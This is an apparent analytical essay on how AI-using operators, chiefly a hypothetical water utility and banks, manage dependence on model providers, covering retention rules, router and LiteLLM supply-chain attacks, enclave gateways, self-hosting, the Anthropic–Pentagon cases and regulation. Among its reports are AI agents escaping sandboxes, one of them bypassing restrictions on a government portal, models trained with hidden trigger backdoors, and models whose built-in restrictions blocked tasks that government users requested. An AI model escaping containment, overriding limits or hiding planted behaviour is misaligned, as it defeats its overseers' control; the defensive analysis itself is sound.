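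Anthropic's reason for the rule is that some misuse can be seen only across many requests. Someone planning a cyberattack could split the work into questions that each look innocent. The rule gives the provider a better chance of catching a malicious customer, but it also creates a store of sensitive text about all the other customers.

The water utility has several thousand alarms a night, so with 30 days of summaries the provider would hold details of about 100,000 alarms at any time, plus 2,880 sets of reservoir readings from the pump-speed service. Replacing site names with codes would help, but someone who knows the area might still recognise a station from its pattern of use.

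Anthropic has since softened the rule. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* calls this a reversal that followed objections from business customers. The 30-day default remains, but eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications. The longer-term replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Anthropic charges nothing for this, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage. CX Today also reports that OpenAI has announced a system for monitoring safety without keeping customers' text.

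An operator shouldn't rely on the temporary option to protect its data, since Anthropic says it may change or withdraw that option. Anthropic also lets an organisation turn on retention for one workspace, a separate area of its account, while its other workspaces keep zero retention. The utility could then use the newest models only for harmless text and send engineering data only to an older model with zero retention. Its gateway can enforce this separation because it already controls which program may use which model, but it can't check that the provider has deleted anything.

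The operator's own records pose a similar problem. PayPal's system for collecting performance figures reads the traffic without storing the text, which leaves less for an intruder to steal. But staff investigating an odd answer may be unable to see the question that produced it. The utility could reasonably keep a record of every tool call that changes a pump speed and delete the text of the alarm summaries after a few days.

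### Untrusted routers

Like any intermediary, a gateway can expose or alter the traffic it carries, and it also holds the provider keys. Sasidharan and colleagues accept that their gateway is a high-value target and say its security must match the most sensitive work it handles.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, investigated what happens when strangers run the gateway. They tested routers, third-party services that pass requests on to several providers, by buying access to 28 paid ones through online marketplaces and collecting 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley (2026) describes the full paper's method in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. The team sent a coding agent's traffic through each router, ran every returned tool call in an isolated test environment, and watched for suspicious connections and file changes. They also let the routers see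 credentials that the team owned, and monitored whether anyone used them.

One of the 28 paid routers and eight of the 400 free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls. For 17 of the free routers, someone used a monitored Amazon cloud credential after it had passed through the router. One free router took cryptocurrency using a private key that the team had planted.

About 2% of the routers tampered with tool calls, and about 4% of the free ones misused a cloud credential. These figures are probably minimums. Two of the nine routers that tampered hid it under some conditions, so a short trial might have missed it, and a router that only copies data may never be detected. But Crosley notes that the sample came from the cheap end of the market, much of it Chinese-language, and left out enterprise services. It is therefore weak evidence for a utility trying to judge whether a large cloud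 company would do the same. The sample also included only 28 paid routers, one of them bad, which is too few to show whether paid routers are safer than free ones.

Liu and colleagues also ran decoy routers with weak security. Other people's traffic soon began to flow through them, about 2 billion tokens in all. This traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions, and in 401 of those sessions the agent was already running commands without asking anyone. The users may not have known that their traffic passed through these routers, because routers often pass requests to other routers and a customer chooses only the first. A utility that buys AI through a reseller should therefore require the reseller to name every company that handles its traffic in readable form.

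### The LiteLLM compromise

An operator that runs its own gateway still relies on other people's code. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions searched the machines where they ran for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent what they found to an outside server.

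*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives the maintainers' account of the cause. They believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that the project used when it built new versions. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's build system fetched it without specifying a known version. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, so the compromised scanner could read them. The attackers then used the credentials to publish their own versions of LiteLLM. A scanner doesn't need publishing credentials, so least privilege inside the build system would probably have stopped the attack.

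The maintainers say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives a window of almost three hours, from 10:39 to 13:38 UTC. heise's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* reports that people and automated systems download LiteLLM about 3.4 million times a day, so 40 minutes covers around 94,000 downloads and three hours more than 420,000. Neither figure is a count of victims, because many of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions and one machine can download the software repeatedly.

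Organisations that used LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made package of the gateway and its components) were not affected, because the image specified exact versions of those components. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed a bad version to replace every credential on the affected machine. For a utility, that could mean changing the keys for all its AI providers on the same day.

The maintainers replaced their own credentials, paused new releases and brought in Google's Mandiant security team. By 30 March they had a new build system with separate environments and had released a clean version. They now sign their container images so users can check where an image came from. Dholakia and Jaff also planned to wait before adopting new versions of other people's software, to give investigators time to find problems.

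### Self-hosting and fixed versions

Running its own gateway protects the utility from dishonest routers, provided the gateway connects directly to the provider, but not from flaws in the gateway software. Crosley describes a flaw in LiteLLM that let any authenticated user obtain the provider credentials stored in the gateway. That undermines the separate credentials in the permission table, since someone who stole the alarm program's credential could have obtained the provider credentials used for every other program. LiteLLM issued fixes in August 2026.

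The damage would depend on what else the gateway held. A thief with the provider key could run up the utility's bill but not set a pump speed. The utility can keep the credential for the pumps inside its own network, on the machine that carries out tool calls. An intruder in the gateway could still alter the model's answers, but the limits on that machine would remain in force.

Pinning the software version would have protected operators in March, because their systems would not have installed the malicious releases. But a pinned version also keeps its existing flaws. After the attack, LiteLLM recommended version 1.82.6 or earlier as safe. According to Crosley, every final release from before 9 August contained the credential flaw, so an operator that followed the March advice and never updated remained exposed to it. Waiting a week before installing routine updates would avoid most short-lived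 malicious releases, but the operator then needs someone who reads security notices and can install urgent fixes sooner. Signatures help verify where a release came from, but they don't protect against malicious code added before the maintainers sign it.

### Checks at the operator's end

The operator can also inspect each tool call just before carrying it out. Liu and colleagues tested three defences of this type. Crosley reports that the most effective was a gate that blocked commands unless they used approved internet addresses and software packages. It stopped all 1,000 malicious samples and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. It stopped none of the malicious commands when the simulated attackers knew about the gate and designed those commands to fit its rules.

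Software that looked for unusual tool calls did worse. It caught 89% of the straightforward attacks and about half of the disguised ones, and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless commands. A log of all requests and answers blocked no attacks, but it would help staff work out afterwards what an attacker had seen.

A coding agent is a difficult case because it can run almost any command. An attacker can do much less with the utility's pump tool, which accepts only a station number and a speed. The check can reject everything outside the permitted range, even if the attacker knows the rule. It can't detect a wrong speed within that range, and an intruder who controls the gateway could keep choosing the most expensive or damaging permitted setting.

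Liu and colleagues want providers to sign their answers so that customers can detect any alteration in transit. They found no major provider that did this for tool calls. Signatures would also do nothing about a router that secretly copies requests.

### Gateways in attested hardware

Another defence is to let the gateway read or change traffic only inside an enclave, a protected region of memory that even the machine's administrator can't read. Some processors support enclaves, and the hardware produces a signed statement containing a fingerprint of the program inside. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a trusted version, a process called remote attestation.

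Xie, Wu and colleagues built a router of this kind in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026). The enclave holds only the 851 lines of code that pass messages between customer and provider, while accounts and billing stay on the ordinary machine. The four kinds of attack from the router study succeeded against an ordinary router but failed against this one. The router added a median of about 6 milliseconds to a small request and 52 milliseconds to a one-megabyte request.

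The design protects the text, but the person who runs the machine can still see the size and timing of each message. Xie and colleagues warn that this information can be enough to reconstruct parts of an answer. The provider keys also stay on the ordinary machine, so credential-stealing software, like the malicious versions of LiteLLM, could still take them. And the design assumes the enclave hardware has no exploitable flaw.

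Filtering data inside the enclave would also make it harder to audit. The enclave is small enough to audit because it passes every message on unchanged. PayPal's gateway needs far more code because it translates messages and removes sensitive data. A utility could instead filter the text on its own machine, then send it through a sealed router. This makes most sense when another company runs the router, because the utility's own filter still has to read everything.

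*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) puts more decisions inside the enclave. The customer specifies which provider to try first, which alternatives the gateway may use, and after which kinds of failure. For example, the customer might allow provider B only if provider A times out. When the answer is complete, the enclave signs a record of the route, the usage and the expected charge, and the customer's software checks it. Provider keys enter the enclave encrypted, so the ordinary machine never has them in readable form.

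For the pump-speed service, the utility could hold each plan until it has verified the signed record. In Wang and Tian's tests on a single machine, finishing and checking the record took less than 0.4 milliseconds for 95% of requests. The evidence from real use is limited to 30 requests on Amazon's cloud, each with only one permitted route. The design also can't guarantee that the service stays available, since whoever runs the machine can discard the traffic.

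Both designs assume an honest provider. If the provider itself returns a bad pump plan, a sealed gateway passes it on unchanged, and the utility has to rely on its own limits on pump speeds and reservoir levels.

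## The case for running the model where the provider cannot reach it

A gateway can't protect an operator from the provider. Supporters of a third approach conclude that an operator is safe from a provider only when the operator controls both the machines that run the model and the version that runs on them. Controlling the machines stops the provider from reading requests or switching the service off, and controlling the version stops it from changing the model without warning.

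Both kinds of control depend on who holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how the model answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and it stays the same until someone alters or replaces that copy.

### Four places to run a model

The water utility now uses a public API, where the company that trained the model (the developer) usually runs it too. The utility sees only what it sends and what comes back.

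A cloud company can host a copy of the model instead. The developer supplies the weights, and the cloud company becomes the provider. The developer's remaining access depends on the terms. For instance, Anthropic's 30-day retention rule still applies when a cloud company hosts the model.

A closed model, whose developer doesn't publish the weights, can also run in an enclave on machines that the customer controls. The weights arrive encrypted, and the developer releases the key only after the enclave proves through remote attestation that it is running the agreed software. The customer can check that the same software has no way to send prompts out. Both sides have to trust the maker of the processor. If the enclave needs a new key each time it restarts, the developer also keeps some power over the model because it can withhold the key.

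Finally, the operator can download an open-weight model and run it on its own hardware, with no outside company involved in the daily running.

The table gives the usual division of control, though contracts vary.

| Arrangement | Who can see prompts | Who can change the model | Who can stop it | Who can add safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | The operator, the developer and any intermediary | The developer | The developer, any intermediary and the operator | The developer in and around the model, the operator on its own side |
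| Cloud company's hosted copy | The operator and the cloud company, and the developer if the terms allow | The cloud company, with versions from the developer | The cloud company and the operator, and the developer if it can end the licence | The developer through training, the cloud company and the operator around the model |
| Closed model in a customer-controlled enclave | The operator | The developer makes new versions, and the operator decides whether to install them | The operator, and the developer if it controls the key | The developer through training, the operator around the model |
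| Open-weight model on the operator's hardware | The operator | The operator | The operator | The operator, in and around the model |

Running a copy of the model on a cloud company's servers can protect the utility from the developer, but the cloud company can still read the utility's prompts or shut the service down, so the utility gains less than it may expect by moving from one large company to another.

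### What Anthropic could reach at the Pentagon

The best evidence on what a developer can do after handing over a model comes from a lawsuit. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered Claude removed after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In a memo justifying the label, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

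Judge Rita Lin rejected that claim on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Neither side disputed how this worked:

- Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and its part in the deployment ends there.
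- The deployed model is static, so it can't change or degrade on its own.
- Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down the deployed model, and it can't see the Pentagon's prompts.
- Anthropic can't patch the model as a software company patches a program. It has to train a new model, which replaces the old one completely.
- The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before the Pentagon approves it for use.

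The testers give the model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its answers with baselines and human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

Most of these facts come from sworn statements by Anthropic executives, who had an obvious interest in describing the company's access as narrow. The government's retreat is therefore better evidence than the statements. On 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off access during an operation. A week later he submitted a second statement that discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". The Pentagon produced no proof of a kill switch, although it had every reason to do so.

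The findings show that such an arrangement is possible, but a customer without the Pentagon's bargaining power may not get one. Anthropic had undergone 18 months of vetting for its security clearance and held an agreement worth up to $200 million. The findings also concern only Anthropic and don't establish what the contractors and cloud companies that ran the platforms could see or switch off.

### The next version

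On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

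*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had already raised this concern at the hearing in May. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he told the lawyers to set aside the idea of a real-time kill switch, because the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable.

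Both courts can be right about the technology. Judge Lin's findings describe one version after installation, when the provider can no longer control it, while the appeals court was concerned with later versions, whose behavior the provider still decides.

The government argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update. Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon controls when it deploys a new model, so the danger wasn't urgent enough to justify acting before Anthropic could respond. The appeals court in effect replied that a customer can refuse the next version for a while, but not forever.

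The courts also applied different laws. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and challenges to the two designations go to different courts, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The statute before Judge Lin concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The appeals court applied a 2018 law, which it read as covering anyone who may manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

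The appeals ruling may be overturned. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" in the 2018 law requires deliberate subversion and deceit. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for basing key parts of its interpretation on a dictionary. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will. A reversal could change what counts as a supply chain risk, but developers would still shape each new version of a model through training.

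The importance of the "amber" objection depends on the task. Armed forces face opponents who may have newer models, but the water utility does not, and a model that summarises its alarms well today should still do so in two years if the alarms are similar. Security is the main exception, because attackers can keep searching for instructions that fool an unchanging model.

Changing developers wouldn't remove the problem either. The government conceded before Judge Lin that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and every developer shapes its models through training. A customer could escape this dependence by modifying the model. Trope (2026) argues in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the US military needs intellectual property rights that let it modify and upgrade its AI systems with or without the contractor. The military might have the staff to use such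 rights, but few water utilities would.

### Freezing a version and approving the next

Suppose the utility runs its pump-speed model on its own machines. It stores the weights and records a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number. The machine checks the fingerprint each time it loads the model. The utility also needs to freeze the standing instruction and the software that runs the model, since changing either can produce different pump plans from the same weights.

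When a new version arrives, engineers install it on a test machine with no connection to the pumps. They replay a year of reservoir readings, including a heatwave, a burst main and a failed sensor, and compare the new version's plans with the old version's and with what the staff did at the time. The new version then runs beside the old one for a month without controlling anything. If the results are good, a named engineer approves the change, and the old version stays on the machine in case the utility needs to switch back to it.

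A month-long trial produces 2,880 plans to compare. If the new version makes a dangerous mistake once in every 10,000 plans, the trial has about a 75% chance of missing it. Testing catches frequent faults much better than rare ones, so the utility still needs its limits on pump speeds and reservoir levels.

Approval also slows updates. If the developer releases a new version every six months and the utility takes three months to approve it, the version in use will always be between three and nine months old. Flaws that the developer has already fixed remain in use at the utility until it approves the new version. A fast track for security fixes would help, but the engineers would still need to run the replay tests, because a version that fixes one flaw can behave differently elsewhere.

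How long the utility can keep using a fixed version of the model depends on which of the four arrangements it has. With an API or a hosted copy, it can ask for a fixed version, but only for as long as the provider offers it. In an enclave, how long the old version keeps running depends on the licence and the key. The utility can keep a downloaded open-weight model for as long as it has machines that can run it.

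### Protection against withdrawal

A model on the utility's own disk keeps working if its developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or has to suspend its service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The developer can stop releasing new versions, but it has no technical way to recall the copy. This is the clearest advantage of open weights over an enclave, where a developer may be able to stop a closed model by withholding a key.

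Running the model on the operator's own machines doesn't protect against an order to the operator to stop using it. When the Pentagon told its departments and contractors to remove Claude, the instruction applied to the users, so it would have covered a copy on their own machines too. A regulator could also forbid a utility from using a particular open-weight model. Even if a model is free to download, its licence may set conditions on commercial or high-risk use.

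The rest of the system can also depend on outside companies without anyone noticing. The software that runs the model may check a licence online when it starts, or fetch a component from a public software library. The utility can test for this by cutting the internet link, switching everything off and starting it again. If the model doesn't restart, someone outside can still stop it.

### Hardware, staff and weaker models

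A large model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes of memory before it handles any requests. Three processors with 140 gigabytes each would leave only 20 gigabytes for requests, so the utility would probably buy four. It would need another four at a second site if it wanted the service to survive a fire or power cut at the first.

Most of this equipment would sit idle. The utility's three uses generate at most 349 requests a day under the limits in its permission table. At 20 seconds each, that is less than two hours of work for one set of processors. The utility would pay for all of the hardware, whereas a provider can spread the cost across many customers. A smaller model would cost less, and conventional optimisation software might set the pump speeds without a language model.

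The utility also needs staff to maintain the machines. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five people, and those who can maintain AI hardware are in demand elsewhere. The utility can avoid most of this expense if it has followed the advice on separation, because local controllers can then follow a stored schedule if the model fails overnight, and the repair can wait until engineers arrive in the morning.

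The utility may also have to accept a weaker model, since open-weight models generally trail the strongest closed ones. General test scores are a poor guide to how much this would matter to a particular operator, because they cover subjects such as advanced mathematics that don't come up in a maintenance office. The utility could instead give a closed model and an open one the same 500 old inspection notes and have a planner mark the drafts without knowing which model wrote them. If the closed model got 480 right and the open one 470, the utility might accept ten more corrections in exchange for independence. The result could be very different for work that needs long chains of reasoning, such as tracing a fault through several systems.

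The utility also doesn't need the same arrangement for every task. The case for using its own hardware is strongest for the pump-speed service, because that service acts without approval and losing it would be expensive. Maintenance orders could stay with a hosted model, since planners can write them by hand for a few weeks. The alarm summaries could stay on a public API if the utility accepts what they reveal.

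### Safeguards that stay behind

A provider can't notice misuse if it can't see the prompts. Judge Lin describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Training makes the model more likely to follow human intentions, separate safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy sets out what customers have agreed not to do.

Claude Gov's second layer of safeguards was much more limited. It recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce its usage policy. This gave the Pentagon the independence it wanted, but it meant that only the Pentagon and its contractors could act on a worrying score.

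A utility that runs its own model has the same duty to monitor for misuse as a commercial provider, but fewer people to do it. If an intruder stole the alarm program's credential and asked the model how to disable the pumps' safety switches, a commercial provider might recognise the request and block it, or connect it with similar requests from other customers' accounts. On the utility's own machine, the request would go unnoticed unless the utility had installed a filter and someone read the alerts. Reading them is manageable, since a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of requests would produce three or four false alarms a day. But the utility would not see similar attempts on neighbouring utilities.

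Some operators will be glad to lose the provider's safeguards, because the safeguards also block legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. An operator that runs the model itself can remove an overcautious filter without asking anyone.

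Refusals that come from training are harder to remove because they are stored in the weights. Moving a closed model into an enclave won't stop it from declining a question about chlorine dosing. The utility can retrain an open-weight model to answer, but retraining can also weaken refusals the utility wants to keep.

### Hidden behaviour in the weights

An operator can hold a model's weights and still not know everything the model will do. In an ordinary program, an engineer can read the code and may find an instruction to stop the pumps on a certain date. A model has no such readable instruction in its weights because its behavior is spread across billions of numbers, and no existing method of inspection can rule out unwanted behavior.

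Testing has the same limitation. If someone trained a model to choose damaging pump speeds whenever a particular sequence of four words appeared in its input, the model would still behave perfectly in every ordinary test. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 160 million billion four-word sequences, and testers who tried a million every second would need about 5,000 years to get through them.

The developer could have planted such a behaviour, but so could a rogue employee or an outsider who slipped text into the training data. Someone could also have altered the file on the website that distributes it. Checking the file against the developer's fingerprint catches only changes made after the fingerprint was published. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which worries some Western operators. Running such a model offline means no data goes back to China, but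 it doesn't show how the model was trained.

In her order, Judge Lin accepted Anthropic's evidence that the Pentagon's tests were sufficient, because the government offered no evidence that they would miss a vulnerability planted by Anthropic. She also wrote that many defence technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection. She concluded that the government had no particular reason to suspect Anthropic. That finding is based on the evidence in one case and does not prove that the weights are free of planted vulnerabilities.

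Open weights make it easier to search a model for hidden behaviour. The utility, or a laboratory working for it, can run as many tests as it likes without alerting the developer, and can examine the model's internal activity as the model runs. Retraining may weaken a hidden behaviour, but it can also leave it intact. A closed model in an enclave usually allows only tests from the outside.

Isolation limits what a hidden behaviour can do. A model with no route to the internet can't send the utility's network diagrams to anyone, and nobody outside can send it a command directly. But a date could still trigger the behaviour, as could a phrase in a contractor's fault report that the utility feeds to the model. The utility therefore has to give a model on its own machines the same narrow permissions it would give one on somebody else's.

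## The case for supervising providers instead of relying on each operator

An operator that runs a model on its own machines still has to rely on the developer's account of how the model was trained. Supporters of public supervision want the law to impose duties on providers and a public body to enforce them.

The water utility has little bargaining power. It sends at most a few hundred requests a day, so a provider would lose almost nothing by refusing to let the utility's engineers see its training records. Separate inspections would also duplicate work. If 500 utilities each sent two auditors for a week, the inspections would take about 20 years of staff time, mostly on the same questions. A supervisor can ask those questions once, and a provider that refuses to answer may lose a whole sector's business.

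The Carnegie paper supports public action on wider grounds. Pendleton and colleagues find that few guardrails have emerged for AI's most acute risks, even though a handful of private companies now run much of what daily life depends on. They apply established practices for reducing the risk of new technology to AI in critical infrastructure, and address the resulting recommendations to every branch of the federal and state governments, as well as to businesses and non-governmental bodies. They argue for acting now partly because current investment is strong enough to pay for resilience measures, and they expect that opportunity to be short.

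Some providers accept part of the case. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, hosting companies, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. The utility would then have duties too, which is reasonable for its own passwords and pumps, but those duties wouldn't secure a model it can't inspect.

### What only the provider can see

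On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training an agent on search tasks inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The agent found a gap in the sandbox's network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got a question through, and that an employee confirmed seeing the alert within another three minutes. An automatic stop should then have ended the run but failed, and staff needed roughly 2.5 hours from the alert to shut it down themselves.

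OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It described its new controls on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 explains how the halt system works in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A central "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the machines that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The delay arises because those machines briefly store the result of a permission check, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If the Control Room breaks, the models stop.

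The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. OpenAI also stops a job automatically, though, if monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet. The Control Room covers research, so the figure doesn't show how fast OpenAI could halt the service that a utility uses.

No customer could have discovered any of this from its own traffic, because the alarm summaries would have looked the same on 20 September as on the day before. Yet a utility deciding whether to adopt the provider's next model would want to know that an earlier candidate had escaped its sandbox and that the automatic stop had failed.

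Outside investigators can learn more than customers if the provider lets them. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls that kept them offline and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through an internal service for managing software components. The security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on its investigation, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports. A bank that reads only a provider's account of such an event may form too favourable a view.

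### Who has to be told

OpenAI publishes reports of such events under a voluntary policy, which it introduced on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new internal process for raising safety issues. 日本時事新聞 reports that any employee can propose an incident for publication and that an internal safety group decides when staff disagree. The company discloses safeguard failures when it considers this possible and appropriate, even if nobody was harmed.

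Under the policy, the September escape became public within five days, but other notices have come much later. In June, an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and the authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records, but three months is a long time for a health system's owner to go without checking its own logs.

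Several laws require someone to report incidents, but few of them require a provider to tell its customers.

| Rule | Who must report | Who receives the report | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone |
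| EU AI Act | Developers of models that pose systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident |
| EU rules for financial firms (DORA) | The bank or other financial firm | Its supervisor, and clients whose financial interests suffer | A major computer incident |
| UK rules for critical third parties | Suppliers that the Treasury has designated | Regulators and the affected financial firms | Serious disruption of a key service, or a serious threat to firms' data |
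| US health privacy law (HIPAA) | A company that handles patient data for a hospital | The hospital | A breach of unprotected patient data |

CIO Dive reports that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to the California law and to the code of practice under the EU AI Act. The framework has a section on reporting incidents outside the company. The EU code gives signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But these reports go to officials, and a utility would hear only if the officials passed on a warning.

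None of the five rules appears to have obliged OpenAI to tell a water utility about the September escape. The utility's remaining option is a contract that requires the provider to notify it of serious safety incidents, including those involving unreleased models. A small customer will struggle to get that term, which is the strongest reason to put the duty in law.

### What DORA requires of banks and their suppliers

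Finance has gone furthest in regulating suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers digital and data services that a company delivers through computer systems on an ongoing basis, which is broad enough to include an AI model offered through an API.

Suppose a European bank uses an external model to block suspicious card payments. If the bank classes this as a critical or important function, DORA requires a contract that covers:

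- where the provider will process and store data, with notice before it changes the location
- measurable service targets, and notice of anything that could seriously affect the provider's ability to meet them
- help during a computer incident, free or at a price agreed beforehand
- access, inspection and audit by the bank, an auditor it appoints, and its regulator
- the return of the bank's data in a usable form if the provider becomes insolvent or the contract ends
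- a transition period in which the provider keeps the service running while the bank moves

The value of these terms depends on how the parties fill them in. If the contract requires the model to answer 99.9% of requests but sets no target for wrongly blocked payments, the provider could install a new version that doubles wrong blocks and still meet its targets. A bank that wants notice of model changes needs to name them in the contract.

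Audit rights are hard for a single operator to use. A provider with thousands of customers can't let each one inspect its data centres, because an inspection by one bank could expose another's information. DORA lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance when this happens, and banks can share an audit. But an auditor who routinely checks data centres' locks and backup generators may still know little about assessing a model. Deciding whether six months of training has made a model less reliable at spotting fraud, for example, requires tests designed for that purpose.

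DORA also makes the bank responsible for an exit plan. The bank has to identify alternatives, document how it would move, and test and review the plan. It must be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming its service to customers. It also needs the right to end the contract when the provider seriously breaks its terms or shows weak security, or when the contract keeps the regulator from supervising the bank effectively. Outside finance, the EU Data Act requires cloud and other data-processing companies to remove obstacles to switching and help customers move, as Wee's article in Internet Policy Review notes. Both laws deal better with data than with model behavior.

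### How regulators choose critical suppliers

DORA supplements contracts, which each protect a single bank, with direct oversight of providers whose failure could hurt many banks at once. Each financial firm keeps a register of its technology contracts, and the EU's authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use the registers to identify critical providers. The authorities consider how far a failure would spread, how important the dependent firms are, whether those firms use the service for critical functions, and how hard the provider would be to replace.

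One of the three authorities then leads the oversight of each provider. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If the provider withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the authority can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The recommendations aren't binding, but if a provider ignores them, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. Such an order also penalizes the bank, which loses a tool it has built its fraud checks around.

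The EU published its first list in November 2025. It named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg, but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

In the UK, the Treasury designates the suppliers, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the FCA oversee them together. The Treasury began in July 2026 with the same four cloud companies. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. Again, none is a standalone AI laboratory. The regulators require designated suppliers to map their own supply chains, test how they would cope with disruption, and report serious incidents to both the regulators and the affected firms.

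A bank that calls Anthropic's or OpenAI's API directly therefore uses a provider outside the UK regime. A bank that gets the same model through Amazon or Microsoft may be better placed, but as Wraight notes, oversight covers only specific systemic services, and a hosted model may not be among them. Even if it is, the regulators' main concern is whether the service stays up, so they would learn more about the data centre than about the company that trained the model.

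The regime has a sensible rationale. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* that when the same providers serve thousands of firms, one failure can affect the wider financial system. The same reasoning would apply to an AI laboratory once enough banks depended on it for critical work. The Treasury expects to designate few companies, but the law sets no maximum. Some officials want to consider going further. *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the FCA's Sheldon Mills wants a review of whether general-purpose models need regulation as they come to shape people's financial decisions.

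### Energy, health and government purchasing

Outside finance, the rules mostly cover operators' own conduct. In the United States, the mandatory reliability standard CIP-013 requires large electricity companies to plan for supply-chain risk when they buy certain grid control systems. The plan must cover how vendors will report security incidents, disclose known weaknesses and control remote access. But the standard binds only the electricity company, and it doesn't cover the final contract terms or whether the vendor keeps to them. A company that asks for incident notices can comply even if it doesn't get them. The standard has no provisions specific to AI.

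American water utilities have even fewer rules to cite when they negotiate with AI suppliers. Federal law requires all but the smallest utilities to assess risks to their electronic systems, but it doesn't set terms for those suppliers. The EU classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and imposes duties on testing, records and human oversight. Those duties won't apply until December 2027, and an optimiser that only tries to save electricity may fall outside the definition.

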